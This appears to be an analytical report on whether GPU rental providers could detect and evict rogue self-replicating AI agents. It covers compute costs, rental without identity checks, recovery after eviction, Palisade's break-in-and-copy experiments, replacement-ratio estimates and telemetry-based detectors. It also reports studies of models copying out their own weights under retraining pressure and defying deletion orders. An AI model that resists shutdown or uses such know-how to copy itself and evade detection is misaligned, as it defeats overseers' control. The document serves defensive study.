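In a 2024 discussion of how dangerous self-copying AI would be, several AI researchers argued about whether firms that rent out GPUs could refuse agents able to pay for them. Richard Ngo thought that a rogue agent might well get away with crimes that earned it money, but that stopping it from paying for compute would be "relatively easy". He reasoned that a group of agents using millions of dollars' worth of compute would in effect be a large criminal organisation, which the authorities have many ways of detecting.

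Ryan Greenblatt disagreed. He argued that to close the legitimate market, governments would have to stop people from buying or renting machines with eight H100s, which he thought could be very difficult. These machines are a standard product that a great many companies use. He suggested that even a model with 5 TB of weights could run on eight to twelve of these machines, connected by ordinary data-centre networking.

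Hjalmar Wijk, who like Greenblatt later investigated the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents, checked the networking claim with a rough calculation. He imagined a model with 10 trillion parameters at 8 bits, which uses a quarter of them for each token, on 20 machines with eight H100s each:

1. Each machine holds some of the model's layers and passes its results for every token on to the next machine. Those results are 32,768 figures, or about 32 kilobytes.
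2. A connection that carries 1 GB a second can therefore pass on about 30,000 tokens a second. Wijk halved this to 15,000 to allow for inefficiency.
3. Each machine does about 250 billion operations per token, so at 15,000 tokens a second it does 3.75 quadrillion operations a second.
4. That is 20 to 25% of what eight H100s can do.

The model would run, though most of the computing power would go to waste. Wijk called the connection borderline and noted that it would be a worse bottleneck for a model that used a smaller fraction of its parameters at a time. This matters to providers because an operator could run a large model on a group of individually unremarkable machines, without one of the specially wired clusters that only a few companies own.

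Wijk also pointed to the many untracked GPUs, including gaming cards. If some countries imposed strict controls, others might keep theirs loose to attract business. He thought agents working in dozens or hundreds of separate groups could be hard to eliminate completely. But he did not think they would get a large share of the world's GPUs, and he expected their position to worsen as manufacturers and governments took more care over who received new ones.

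The two sides are partly answering different questions. Ngo was asking whether rogue agents could grow large without anyone stopping them, and Wijk whether anyone could get rid of the last of them. The cost of renting H100s at $2.40 an hour shows where each argument applies:

| Model | H100s | Rent per hour | Rent per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion parameters at 8 bits | 1 | $2.40 | $21,000 |
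| 1 trillion at 4 bits | 8 | $19.20 | $168,000 |
| 1 trillion at 8 bits | 16 | $38.40 | $336,000 |
| 10 trillion at 8 bits (Wijk's example) | 160 | $384 | $3.4 million |

Ngo's argument is persuasive for the model in the bottom row. Its operator would have to move millions of dollars a year and rent 20 large machines during a shortage, and each payment or contract could lead someone to ask questions. Renting hardware for the model in the top row costs less per year than many small businesses pay for an office. A rental firm would have little reason to investigate such a customer, and if it did, the agent could move to a gaming computer.

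Customers can still rent GPUs without an identity check. The week before the 2024 discussion, one participant had rented three machines with eight H100s each this way. Some platforms advertise the lack of checks, as GPUFlow does in *How to Rent GPUs Without KYC or Identity Verification* (KYC, or "know your customer", is the banking term for such checks). According to GPUFlow, AWS asks for a credit card, a phone number, a verified address and sometimes government identification. GPUFlow sells an alternative, so it has a reason to make its rivals sound burdensome, but its advertisement is good evidence that the alternative exists. As long as it does, strict checks at the largest clouds will mostly send rogue agents to other firms.

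Closing that gap would take rules that bind every firm, and even ambitious proposals set their thresholds too high to close it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to the development of superhuman AI, has drafted an international agreement to bring about that halt. According to MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), the agreement would require registration of every cluster of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, and a coalition of states led by the United States and China would monitor those clusters.

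The drafters chose that threshold with the development of new models in mind, and running an existing model takes much less hardware. One machine with eight H100s falls well below it. Two have exactly 16 H100s and 1,280 GB of memory, enough to hold a trillion parameters at 8 bits with 280 GB left for the KV cache. A limit of one machine would cover the largest open-weight models, but it would also mean registering a great many ordinary businesses, and it still wouldn't cover an agent that needs only one GPU.

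## What does an AI agent lose when its machine is shut down?

A self-hosting agent can download or rebuild almost everything it loses when its machine is shut down, provided that something is still running elsewhere to do it. Recovery takes longer than it does for a miner because the agent keeps far more on its machine: a model of up to a terabyte, many gigabytes of working memory and a set of notes about its tasks.

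### What the agent has on its machine

The table uses the earlier example of a model with 27 billion parameters at 8 bits each. The model runs on an A100 and has already processed 100,000 tokens of text. The replacement machine has a connection of 1 gigabit per second (Gbit/s), or 0.125 gigabytes per second.

| What the agent loses | Size | How it gets a replacement | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
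| Weights | 27 GB | Downloads them again | 216 seconds |
| Running inference software | Small | Starts it and loads the weights | Up to several minutes |
| KV cache | 26 GB | Has the model reread the text | About 35 seconds |
| Text of the session | About 400 KB | Fetches a saved copy | Milliseconds |
| Memory files | Tens of KB | Fetches a saved copy | Less than a millisecond |
| Unsaved work | Varies | Does the work again | The time since the last save |
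| Account, quota and credit | None | Needs new ones | Minutes, weeks or never |

The weights are the largest item the agent loses, but those of an open-weight model are easy to replace because anyone can download them from a public site. Stolen weights from a closed model are not publicly available, so an agent without a second copy loses the model permanently if the provider wipes its disk.

After a model's weights are downloaded, the inference software must read them into GPU memory and prepare itself for the hardware. *ModelLess* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that this step alone takes 244 to 277 seconds for GLM-5.2, a large Chinese model. The researchers, who work at the Chinese company Ant Group, wanted to lend a model's GPUs to other jobs while the model was idle. They cut the time needed to bring the model back to about 4 seconds by keeping its weights in the machine's ordinary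 memory. An evicted agent can't do this because it loses that memory along with the GPU.

The KV cache is nearly as large as the weights in this example, yet the agent has little reason to save it. The model computed the cache from the text of the session, and rerunning the same tokens rebuilds it exactly, as *RISK-KV* (2026) explains. According to *A Survey of LLM Inference Systems* (2025), a cache that the GPU has had to drop can be recomputed or restored from a saved copy, depending mainly on which has less overhead. Here, an agent that saved only the text would resume work sooner, because a saved cache would take 208 seconds to cross the 1 Gbit/s connection, about six times as long as the A100 needs to recompute it.

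Unsaved work is the only thing that nobody can download or recompute from a file. If an agent saves every u seconds and the provider stops it at a random moment, it loses u/2 seconds of work on average. An agent that saves every five minutes therefore loses about two and a half minutes of work.

### Agents that resume after a crash

The "persistent memory" that developers often advertise for their agents consists of notes in ordinary text. Whether the notes survive a shutdown depends on where the agent keeps them, so an agent is not necessarily tied to the machine where it wrote them.

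Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, published in April 2026, describes this problem in a service that runs agents for customers. The engineers first put the harness, the session record and the agent's working files in one container, a sealed-off compartment of a server. When a container failed, the session was lost. They wanted containers to be interchangeable, so they moved the record to a separate log, to which the harness adds every event as it happens. If the harness crashes, a new one reads the log and continues from the last entry, so "nothing in the harness needs to survive a crash".

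Other developers have gone further and saved the whole disk. *SPROUT* (2026) describes a method for training agents to write software that saves the agent's disk and text after every turn. The agent may not leave any command or background program running when a turn ends. Everything that carries over between turns is therefore on the disk, and a new virtual machine can start from the saved copy without the contents of the old machine's memory. The saved copies were meant to let the agent try several continuations from the same point, but they would also let it move to another machine.

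An agent that hasn't saved its progress can lose the work it has completed when its machine is shut down. *NORA* (2026), which describes an agent for research on geographical data, gives the example of a task with five rounds of refinement. If the agent crashes in the third round with no saved progress, it must start again from the first. NORA's agent avoids this by writing its stage, scores and the time to a small file.

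Even an agent that saves regularly may not save everything it needs. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) examined 12 systems for saving and restoring agents and found that some keep only the harness's records, such as the conversation and a list of finished tasks, and leave out the files the agent was working on. After an eviction, such an agent could have a record of completing a report that no longer exists. Old notes can also mislead the agent. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) points out that a technically sound save may still contain a document that failed its checks or a plan based on outdated assumptions. Eviction makes outdated plans likely, because the notes may refer to an account the provider has closed and passwords that no longer work.

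These problems slow an agent down but don't tie it to one machine. A more serious difficulty is that an agent's files can't restart it. When a harness crashes, Anthropic's service keeps running and starts a new one. A rogue agent would need another running copy or a human helper to do the same. If a provider evicts the only running copy, the agent stops, even if its memory files are intact on another computer.

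### What interruptible machines show

Businesses already run language models on machines they may lose at any time. Cloud companies sell idle capacity as spot machines, at discounts of up to 90%, and can take them back after a short warning. Spot customers are therefore a useful comparison for an agent under threat of eviction.

*SpotServe* (2023), an early system of this kind, uses the warning period to move the KV cache to machines that are staying. If a machine disappears sooner than expected, the system gives up the cache, and if no remaining machine holds some part of the weights, it reloads that part from a disk or cloud storage. *ShuntServe* (Jeong, Song and colleagues, 2026) instead sends the text of each unfinished answer to another machine, which recomputes the cache and continues the answer. Meanwhile, the replacement machine loads its share of the weights in the background while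 the old group is still working. If the loading finishes within the warning period, the service hardly stops. In tests on Amazon's cloud, spot machines used this way were about 31% more cost-efficient than ordinary ones, even after interruptions.

Inference therefore tolerates interruption well enough that companies accept it to save money. But *Efficiently Executing High-throughput Lightweight LLM Inference Applications on Heterogeneous Opportunistic GPU Clusters* (2025) observes that research on running models on spot machines relies on the warning given before an interruption. A provider that evicts a rogue agent has no reason to give one. A spot customer also keeps the account, the stored files and the right to ask for another machine, all of which an evicted tenant loses.

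Shi and colleagues measured how much output is lost when work stops abruptly. They ran low-priority work on eight borrowed GPUs and took the GPUs back whenever the owner's model had a request. In one four-hour run, the system paused the unfinished answers and saved their KV caches. In another, it abandoned the answers and started them again later. Pausing produced 22% more text for the same GPU time, so starting over lost about 18% of the possible output, a moderate loss. Long tasks would lose more, because a task that restarts from the beginning after every interruption may never finish.

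### How long a replacement takes

The formula for a miner's useful time, 1 − s/T, applies to agents too, where T is the time between evictions and s the set-up time. The miner in the earlier example needed about 30 seconds to set up. For a self-hosting agent, the download alone can take much longer:

| Weights and connection | Download time | Useful time if evictions come hourly | Useful time if evictions come daily |
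|---|---|---|---|
| 27 GB at 1 Gbit/s | 216 seconds | 94% | 99.8% |
| 27 GB at 10 Gbit/s | 22 seconds | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 TB at 1 Gbit/s | 2 hours 13 minutes | None | 91% |
| 1 TB at 10 Gbit/s | 800 seconds | 78% | 99% |

Hourly eviction barely affects a miner, but it would keep an agent from ever running if it had to download a terabyte at 1 Gbit/s, because the provider would close each account before the download was half finished. An agent with the smaller model would lose little time, and a faster connection would let even the large model run. If providers took a day to find each copy, every agent in the table would lose less than a tenth of its time.

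These figures leave out the time for loading the weights. GLM-5.2's weights took up 373 GB in Shi and colleagues' system. At 10 Gbit/s, downloading them would take about 5 minutes and loading them more than 4, so an agent evicted every hour could work about 84% of the time. At 1 Gbit/s, it could work only 10% of the time. An agent also loses any work it hasn't saved. For the 27 GB model at 1 Gbit/s, with saves every five minutes, this lowers the share of useful time from 94% to about 90%. The download times also assume that the server can send the file that fast, which may not be true.

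All of this assumes that a suitable GPU is free, and the wait for one can easily be longer than the download. Jeong and colleagues checked the supply of spot machines in one of Amazon's American regions for six days in March 2026. H100s were available 28.64% of the time, and they never got a B200, a newer and more powerful chip. Customers who pay full price have better chances, but they also face shortages, as did the intruder who asked Amazon for eight H100s. If an agent waits six hours for each new GPU and providers evict it once a day, it spends a quarter of its time waiting, and the size of its weights has little effect on the total time it loses.

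Jeong and colleagues found that mid-range GPUs, such as the 24 GB L4, had different and often steadier availability. A model with 27 billion parameters fits on one of these GPUs at 4 bits per parameter. An agent with a small model therefore has a shorter download and probably a shorter wait for a GPU. Eviction should work best against agents with very large models during a GPU shortage, and worst against agents with small models when GPUs are plentiful.

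### A laboratory test of moving to a new machine

The calculation so far assumes that somebody competent installs each replacement. In the experiment mentioned earlier, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group, tested whether an agent could do this itself. They published their results in May 2026.

The researchers built web applications with deliberate security weaknesses and put them on machines that already had suitable GPUs. They gave the agent the address of one machine and told it to break in and install a working copy of the model and its harness. A run counted as a success only if the new copy answered requests. Qwen3.6-27B, which ran on a single A100, refused the task in 11 of 59 runs and succeeded in 16 of the other 48, or 33%.

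The failed runs help show what an agent loses when it is evicted. In 20 of the 48 runs the agent never gained full control of the target, and in one more it never started copying. In the other 27 it transferred the weights, but in 11 of those it failed to get the inference software running. For a model of this size, then, copying the weights was easier than getting them to run on the new machine. In a minority of successful runs across the experiment, agents found the same weights publicly available on Hugging Face and downloaded them from there instead of copying them from their own machine, though nobody had suggested it.

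The researchers also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They rented four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, started Qwen3.6-27B on the first, and gave it one prompt. Each copy broke into the next machine through a different weakness and installed another copy there. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each, and the last copy was still working when the researchers ended the test. One completed chain doesn't establish a success rate. If each step succeeded only a third of the time, three in a row would still happen about once in 27 tries.

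For a larger Qwen model with 122 billion parameters, the researchers measured success rates of 19% at the first step, 9% at the second and 6% at the third. The copies ran the same weights, so there is no reason to think they had become less capable, and the weaknesses they had to find differed from one step to the next. But the drop is a reason not to assume that every later copy will do as well as the first.

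Outside experts had reservations. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Antoine Casanova-Mazet of HIM Business School called the result "more a worm with a planner attached" than anything resembling consciousness. Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, said that copying a full language model, unlike copying a small worm, needs a great deal of computing power. Experts in the article also said that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would probably attract attention. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, compared test environments like these to "soft jelly" and expected much less frightening results in a company with even moderate monitoring.

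Air and colleagues acknowledge much of this. Their targets had no web application firewalls and no intrusion detection. They also think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding reachable, vulnerable machines with GPUs, which they didn't test. The objection about traffic is weaker at a company that rents out GPUs, because its customers download large models every day. An agent that paid for its next machine also wouldn't have to break in, so only the copying and installing half of the experiment would apply to it. Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 16 of the 27 runs that reached that half.

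### RepliBench's scores for moving and staying

RepliBench, the UK AI Security Institute's set of tests, measures the same abilities separately. Of its four areas, replication onto new machines and persistence matter most for eviction. In the hardest replication exercise, an agent must install copies of itself across a network, and a copy is then tested on whether it can do the same. For persistence, agents must keep their access to machines and avoid returning to human control for long periods. In one persistence exercise, they must build a system for controlling many machines at once, to a fixed specification.

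When Black and colleagues published the first results in April 2025, the best model had more than a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. On the hardest versions of the tasks, it passed that mark in only 9 groups.

The newest published scores appear to be in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from December 2025, by the AI Security Institute (AISI). On 11 of the 20 evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models had passed 60%. The top five models did best at obtaining money and computing power but, like those in the first tests, struggled to install copies of themselves and keep them running. AISI noted that its tasks are simplified versions of the real ones, and that a real agent would have to complete several in a row undetected.

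Those scores are more than a year old, and the Palisade experiment suggests that one of the two weak areas has improved a lot since. Air and colleagues had several generations of Claude models try to install Qwen on the target machine. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, gained full control of the target in all 36 runs but transferred the weights in only 8 and ended with a working copy in 2. Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, gained control in 35 of 36 runs and ended with a working copy in 29, or 81%. Almost all of the improvement was in the transfer and installation that followed the break-in. Neither model can download its own weights, but an agent running an open-weight model would need the same skills to copy itself.

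There is no comparable evidence on persistence. The Palisade chain lasted less than three hours, and nobody was trying to remove the copies. Providers care most about whether an agent could keep running for weeks while they looked for it, which is also where the evidence is weakest.

### How fast providers would have to evict

If an agent can make copies of itself, a provider needs to know whether it is evicting them faster than they appear. Epidemiologists ask something similar when they estimate how many people each infected person goes on to infect. For agents, let the replacement ratio R be the average number of new copies that each copy makes before a provider evicts it. Suppose a copy makes one attempt after another, each taking a minutes and succeeding with probability p, and that eviction comes after L minutes. Then:

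R = p × L/a

If R is below one, each generation is smaller than the last and the population dies out. If it is above one, the population tends to grow.

The Palisade results give values for a and p. At 54 minutes per attempt and a success rate of one in three, a copy needs three attempts on average, or 162 minutes, to replace itself. R therefore stays below one as long as the copy is evicted within about 2.7 hours. The next table keeps the 54 minutes and varies the success rate, including the 6% that the larger Qwen model reached at the third step and the 81% that Claude Opus 4.6 achieved when installing Qwen.

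| Success rate | R with eviction after 1 hour | R with eviction after 1 day | Longest delay that keeps R below one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.07 | 1.6 | 15 hours |
| 33% | 0.37 | 8.9 | 2.7 hours |
| 81% | 0.90 | 22 | 1 hour 7 minutes |

When the ratio R is below one, it also determines how much damage a single escaped copy can do, because each escaped copy leads on average to 1/(1 − R) copies in total, including itself. That is 1.6 copies at R = 0.37 and ten at R = 0.9. A provider therefore gains from acting quickly even when the population is bound to shrink.

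Delays this short may be unrealistic, because detecting an agent can take far longer than stopping it. In July 2026, AISI had to stop agents on its own systems that had acted against real people and organisations on the internet in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking test, according to its *Incident Report*. Staff contained the incident about an hour after discovering it, but the relevant delay begins when a copy starts work. Air and colleagues cite an estimate by the security company Mandiant that companies take a median of 10 days to detect an intruder. With a delay that long, R would be about 89 at a 33% success rate. A provider would probably lower R more by finding agents sooner than by closing their accounts faster.

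Several of the assumptions behind these numbers favour the agent, and the numbers are not a forecast. The success rate comes from attacks on planted weaknesses in machines known to have GPUs. Real targets would be harder to find and break into, and the easy ones would run out. The rate also leaves out 11 refused runs. Counting them as failures lowers it to 27% and raises the limit from 2.7 hours to 3.3. The formula counts part of an attempt as part of a success, although a copy evicted halfway through an attempt achieves nothing. If eviction came after exactly one hour, a copy would finish one attempt, and R would be 0.33 instead of 0.37. The formula also treats evictions as independent, but a provider that has found one copy may learn how to find the rest.

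Other assumptions favour the provider. A copy could make several attempts at once, and better models would succeed more often. The 54 minutes also include the time spent breaking in, which an agent with money could skip by renting its next machine. Its replacement ratio would then depend on how much it earned, how many accounts it could open and whether a GPU was available.

R is an average, so a line of copies can die out by chance even when R is above 1. If R is 1.5 and the number of new copies varies at random (following a Poisson distribution), a line that begins with one copy dies out about 42% of the time, because the first few copies may all fail. A provider therefore has the best chance of ending an outbreak while there are very few copies.

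### Whether an agent would leave when it stopped paying

Someone who runs a cryptominer for money gives up once a new account costs more than it earns. Would an agent do the same?

What an agent loses depends on what it is trying to do. An agent run purely to earn money would be as sensitive to costs as a miner, and its owner would shut it down when it lost money. An agent with a limited task might stop when the task was finished. But for an agent that has to keep running to pursue its goal, rent is only an expense. Higher prices or stricter identity checks might keep it from getting a machine, but they would not give it a reason to stop trying. It might turn to stolen accounts or a cheaper model, where a miner's operator would have given up.

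There is little evidence that today's models have a lasting drive of this kind. AISI has seen no model in its tests spontaneously try to copy itself. Air and colleagues, who told their agents to copy themselves, also say that current systems may not have such a motive. But models have behaved as if they had one under some conditions. Air and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhang and colleagues (2025) in which more than half of the models tested tried to replicate when they had access to a cluster of machines and their work came under pressure. They also cite a 2024 study of Claude 3 Opus. After training on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests, the model copied out its own weights in 35 to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without that training. *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a study in which models defied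 orders and deceived users when asked to delete another model.

Air and colleagues expect the motive to become more likely as developers train agents for longer tasks, because an agent usually gets more done if nobody shuts it down. This argument is theoretical, but a provider doesn't have to settle it, because a person can instruct an agent to keep itself running, as the researchers at Palisade did.

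A difference in motive would also change what counts as success for the provider. If a provider removes 999 of 1,000 miners, the operator loses 99.9% of the income, and the remaining miner earns a few cents a day. That miner can't open accounts or rebuild the operation by itself, but a single remaining agent might be able to. At R = 2 (eviction after 5.4 hours in the Palisade example), one copy would grow to about a thousand in ten generations, or roughly two days, if it didn't run out of targets.

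Removing every copy of an agent is hard even for a provider that rarely misses one. Suppose there are 100 copies, and providers have a 99% chance of finding each one before it moves. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one escapes is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. A 99% eviction rate would ruin a mining business, but it might set a group of agents back by only a few days. Each provider can also search only its own machines, so one company could evict every copy it hosts while another copy kept running at a competitor. Palisade researcher Jeffrey Ladish warned, in a comment quoted by Futurism, that a rogue AI may soon be impossible to stop because it could spread to thousands of computers. That goes well beyond what Palisade's experiment tested, since no defender was trying to stop the copies.

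## Can a provider tell AI inference from mining and other work?

A provider can evict only the workloads it finds. Large cloud companies find many miners automatically, because mining leaves traces that little other software does. Inference leaves traces too, and a provider could probably tell it from mining most of the time, but the published tests don't measure how reliably.

### What gives a miner away

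Nearly every miner has to contact a pool to get jobs and report its shares, and security teams keep lists of pool addresses. AWS's *GuardDuty EC2 finding types* describes an alert that GuardDuty, Amazon's threat-detection service, raises when a customer's machine contacts an address associated with cryptocurrency, and another it raises when the machine looks up the name of such a site. Both rely on network logs, so GuardDuty doesn't need to look inside the machine. Google Cloud's *Cryptomining detection best practices* describes equivalent alerts. AWS also advises customers to watch for connections to port 3333, a numbered network channel that many pools use.

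Mining code is recognisable too. Google Cloud can scan the memory of a customer's virtual machine from the hypervisor, the software that lets several virtual machines share one computer. The scan compares hashes of the memory's contents with those of known mining programs. It also looks for patterns such as "proof-of-work constants", the fixed numbers used in a mining algorithm's calculations. An operator can rewrite the rest of the program, but if they changed these constants, the cryptocurrency's network would reject the hashes the miner produced.

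AWS also tells customers to look for sustained CPU or GPU use that doesn't fit their normal business, because miners run continuously. Sustained load alone is weak evidence, since film rendering and scientific simulations can keep processors busy for days, but sustained load and a connection to a mining pool together leave little doubt that a machine is mining.

These signs don't depend on the type of machine. AWS's *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign on Amazon EC2* describes an intruder who used stolen credentials to mine on customers' accounts, starting on November 2, 2025. The miners were running within ten minutes of each break-in. The intruder set up groups of machines that could grow to 999 each, some with GPUs meant for machine learning. The intruder also turned on deletion protection, which victims had to turn off before they could remove the miners.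 Judging by the list of machines alone, the customer could have been a company starting a large AI project. AWS recognised the campaign by its contact with mining sites and the accounts' unusual behaviour.

A match also largely settles what the provider should do. AWS requires written approval for mining and bans it on free-tier machines and with promotional credit.

But Google and Amazon offer these detection services mainly to protect customers from intruders. Someone who opens an account to mine has no reason to switch them on, and the companies publish less about how they police such accounts. Google also can't scan the memory of its Confidential VMs, which is encrypted to protect customers' data, and its scans have limited coverage of miners that run on Windows.

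Google's service scans each machine when it starts and every 30 minutes afterwards. If Google evicted a miner every half hour, and each replacement took 30 seconds to set up, mining would still run about 98% of the time. The same schedule would do far more harm to the self-copying agents in the experiment by Air and colleagues, if the scans could recognise them. When each attempt to copy takes 54 minutes and a third of attempts succeed, eviction after half an hour gives a replacement ratio of 1/3 × 30/54, or about 0.19, so the population quickly dies out.

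### What inference looks like from outside

| What a provider can observe | Cryptominer | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Network destinations | Known pools | Sites that host models, which many honest customers use |
| Amount of traffic | Small jobs and shares | Gigabytes to terabytes of weights during set-up, then mostly text |
| Code in memory | Known mining programs and the constants of the algorithm | Standard inference software |
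| Memory use | Depends on the coin; RandomX needs about 2 GB of ordinary memory | Weights and KV cache fill GPU memory and stay there between requests |
| Processor load | Steady and high | Bursts that follow requests, which merge into a steady load on a busy machine |

Inference has no counterpart to the mining pool, because a self-hosting agent gets its work from a harness that can run on the same machine. The agent may contact many websites during its tasks, but there is no website that all such agents have to use.

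A rogue agent's download of its weights is easy to see but unremarkable on a GPU cloud. The nearest GuardDuty alert covers unusually large amounts of data sent by a machine, so it would miss the download but might catch an agent copying its weights to another machine. The alert compares traffic with the machine's own history, so it would be most useful on a hijacked machine that had never sent that much data before.

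Providers could also scan memory for popular inference programs, much as they scan for miners. Google Cloud lists findings for miners, rootkits (software that hides an intruder's presence) and other malware, but none for inference. A scan for inference software would flag every customer who runs a language model, nearly all of whom do so lawfully.

GPU memory gives a better clue to the kind of work. A model's weights stay in memory for as long as the model is in use, so a model waiting for its next request can occupy tens of gigabytes while the GPU is almost idle. A miner has no reason to leave a GPU in this state, because it would earn nothing.

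Power use gives another clue, because it rises and falls with the requests. Wilkins, Kazhamiaka and Rajagopal (2026), in *From Servers to Sites*, describe what happens when a request reaches a model:

1. The GPU reads the incoming text, many tokens at a time, and its power climbs to 80 to 90% of the chip's rated maximum.
2. It writes the reply one token at a time, at 40 to 60% of the maximum, because it spends much of this stage waiting for data from memory.
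3. When the last active request finishes, power falls back towards idle.

An H100 rated at 700 watts would therefore draw about 560 to 630 watts while reading and 280 to 420 while writing. When requests overlap, the GPU may be reading one text while it writes replies to others, so the total draw depends on the mix.

An agent adds further pauses because it has to wait for its tools. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) reports the power use of a coding agent running a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. The GPUs drew about 800 watts while the model generated text and about 150 while the agent ran commands and tests. The CPU stayed active during those pauses. A provider that measured both the GPUs and the CPU would see work move back and forth between them, which does not happen in mining.

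The pattern fades as a machine gets busier. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-PowerTrace*, recorded GPU power ten times a second during 405 inference runs. When requests kept coming, power rose and fell but never returned to the idle level. More requests raised power only until the GPU reached its limit, and then each request took longer. A GPU shared by many agents could therefore draw power almost as steadily as one used for mining, and a provider that looked only for pauses would miss it.

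### Detectors that use a GPU's own readings

Researchers built detectors for covert mining well before they turned to AI. In 2019, Gangwal and colleagues recognised hidden miners using processors' built-in counters of low-level events. They predicted that a miner might escape detection by limiting its activity, but would earn less. In 2023, Xiao and colleagues' *MagTracer* used magnetic signals that leak from a GPU to detect mining on hijacked machines.

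Recent detectors aim at AI training, because proposals to limit training need some way of checking who is doing it. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, ran the largest such test considered here. Rahman works at MIRI, whose proposed halt to AI development would depend on checks of this kind. Telemetry means measurements of a machine's activity that don't reveal the content of the work. Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings that Nvidia's GPUs provide as standard:

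- how busy the processor is
- how busy the memory is
- how much memory is occupied
- power draw
- temperature
- the clock speed of the processor
- the clock speed of the memory
- the rate at which data leaves the GPU for the rest of the computer
- the rate at which data arrives

They took the readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200. The runs consisted of:

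| Type of work | Runs |
|---|---|
| AI training | 867 |
| AI inference | 352 |
| Scientific computing | 65 |
| Cryptocurrency mining | 36 |
| Rendering and video | 36 |
| Idle GPU | 34 |
| Other | 14 |

The researchers divided the recordings into overlapping 30-second windows and calculated 166 statistics for each, such as the average power and how regularly it rose and fell. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees (here 400), then classed each window as training or not. It was right 98.2% of the time on runs that were not in its training data, and wrongly classed about 3% of the other work as training. Five-second windows gave nearly the same accuracy. With undisguised work, the detector was also more than 99% accurate on types of GPU that were not in its training data. A provider with several generations of hardware might therefore need only one detector.

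But the 98.2% score doesn't measure how well the detector tells agents from miners, because the task counts both inference and mining as "not training". If the detector had mistaken every mining run for inference, its score would have been the same. Mining also made up only 2.6% of the runs, so even a test that treated it as a separate class could report high overall accuracy while misclassifying most of the mining runs.

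The appendices describe a version of the detector that comes closer to what a provider would need. It first classifies work as AI or not, relying heavily on how much memory the work occupies and how much power it draws. This first step would separate an agent from a miner. If the work is AI, the detector then separates training from inference, using patterns over time and ignoring absolute levels. Rahman and Tajdari write that their results confirm earlier findings that AI work can be distinguished from mining and rendering. However, neither the main results nor the appendices give an accuracy for the first step alone, or separate figures for mining and inference. The researchers also name inference for many users at once, a common use of rented GPUs, as a gap in their tests.

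One of their experiments shows why a detector has to track how the readings change. They compared training with 286 other set-ups, nearly all of them forms of inference, by the amount of arithmetic done per byte fetched from memory. In 101 cases, this ratio fell within the range for training. The ratio for language models processing a prompt matched training almost exactly, while the ratio for models generating a reply was much lower. The same agent can therefore look like two different kinds of work within a few seconds.

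### A probe on the power cable

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) separated inference from non-AI work in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*. They clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 GPU and made 930 five-second recordings at about 10 million readings a second. They chose an external probe because someone who controls a computer might falsify the readings its GPU reports. A cloud company checking its tenants has less need for an external probe, as long as it controls the hardware and the software that collects the readings.

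The recordings covered seventeen open-weight models with 4 to 21 billion parameters. Each model ran inference and three forms of training, ten times each, for a total of 680 recordings. The other 250 came from twenty-five non-AI workloads, recorded ten times each. The detector sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including for models new to it. Always guessing "training" would have been 55% accurate.

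The detector could be less accurate on inference than its overall accuracy of 97%. It made about 28 errors, and in the worst case, with all of them on the 170 inference recordings, it would have missed one in six. The true figure is probably better. Gargiulo and Kulp also report a score of 0.955 out of 1 on a measure that gives the three classes equal weight, so the detector can't have done very badly on the smaller classes.

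The twenty-five non-AI workloads include sorting, copying data, generating random numbers, an idle GPU and several kinds of matrix multiplication, but not hashing. Matrix multiplication is the main operation in a language model, so it may well be harder to tell from inference than mining would be, though the experiment didn't test this.

The inference in the experiment also differed from an agent's. The models repeatedly processed 512-token passages without generating any text. They ran continuously, so the recordings contain none of the pauses that occur while an agent runs a command. A detector trained on these recordings would need new ones to recognise a GPU that mostly generates text or sits idle.

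Cost also matters to a provider. Fitting a probe to every GPU would be a large job, whereas the standard readings that Rahman and Tajdari used need no new equipment. The probe might not have to be so fast, however, since accuracy was still about 95% when Gargiulo and Kulp kept only one reading in 256.

Benda, Kurshan and Franzon (2026), in *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller*, found clear differences between a "miner" and "inference" on the same model of GPU, an Nvidia L40S. But neither workload resembles the real one closely enough to show how a miner differs from an agent. The "miner" did no hashing. It ran the same matrix multiplication as their training example, yet it drew only a quarter as much power, and the GPU's reported utilization was zero. The "inference" was a toy network of two layers with a pause after each batch.

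Disguising AI training as other work makes it harder to detect but also slows it. Rahman and Tajdari's detector caught only 43% of the hardest kind of disguised training when that kind was new to it, and the methods that Gargiulo and Kulp tested slowed training by 28 to 69%. An agent that only runs inference may not need to disguise its work, because it already resembles that of many paying customers.

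If neither workload is disguised, a provider could probably tell most inference from most mining by how much memory each uses and how its activity varies over time. To measure how often this works, researchers would have to record real miners and agents that read, write and wait for their tools, then report the errors for each. A detector that passed that test could find inference on a machine whose tenant had declared some other use, but it could not show that the inference was rogue.

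### The AI agent that mined

Mining detection has already exposed an AI agent. *Let It Flow* (2025), the technical report on a model named ROME, describes the case. A team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba was training ROME with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that leads to success. During these attempts, ROME could run code and use software tools inside an environment that was supposed to contain it.

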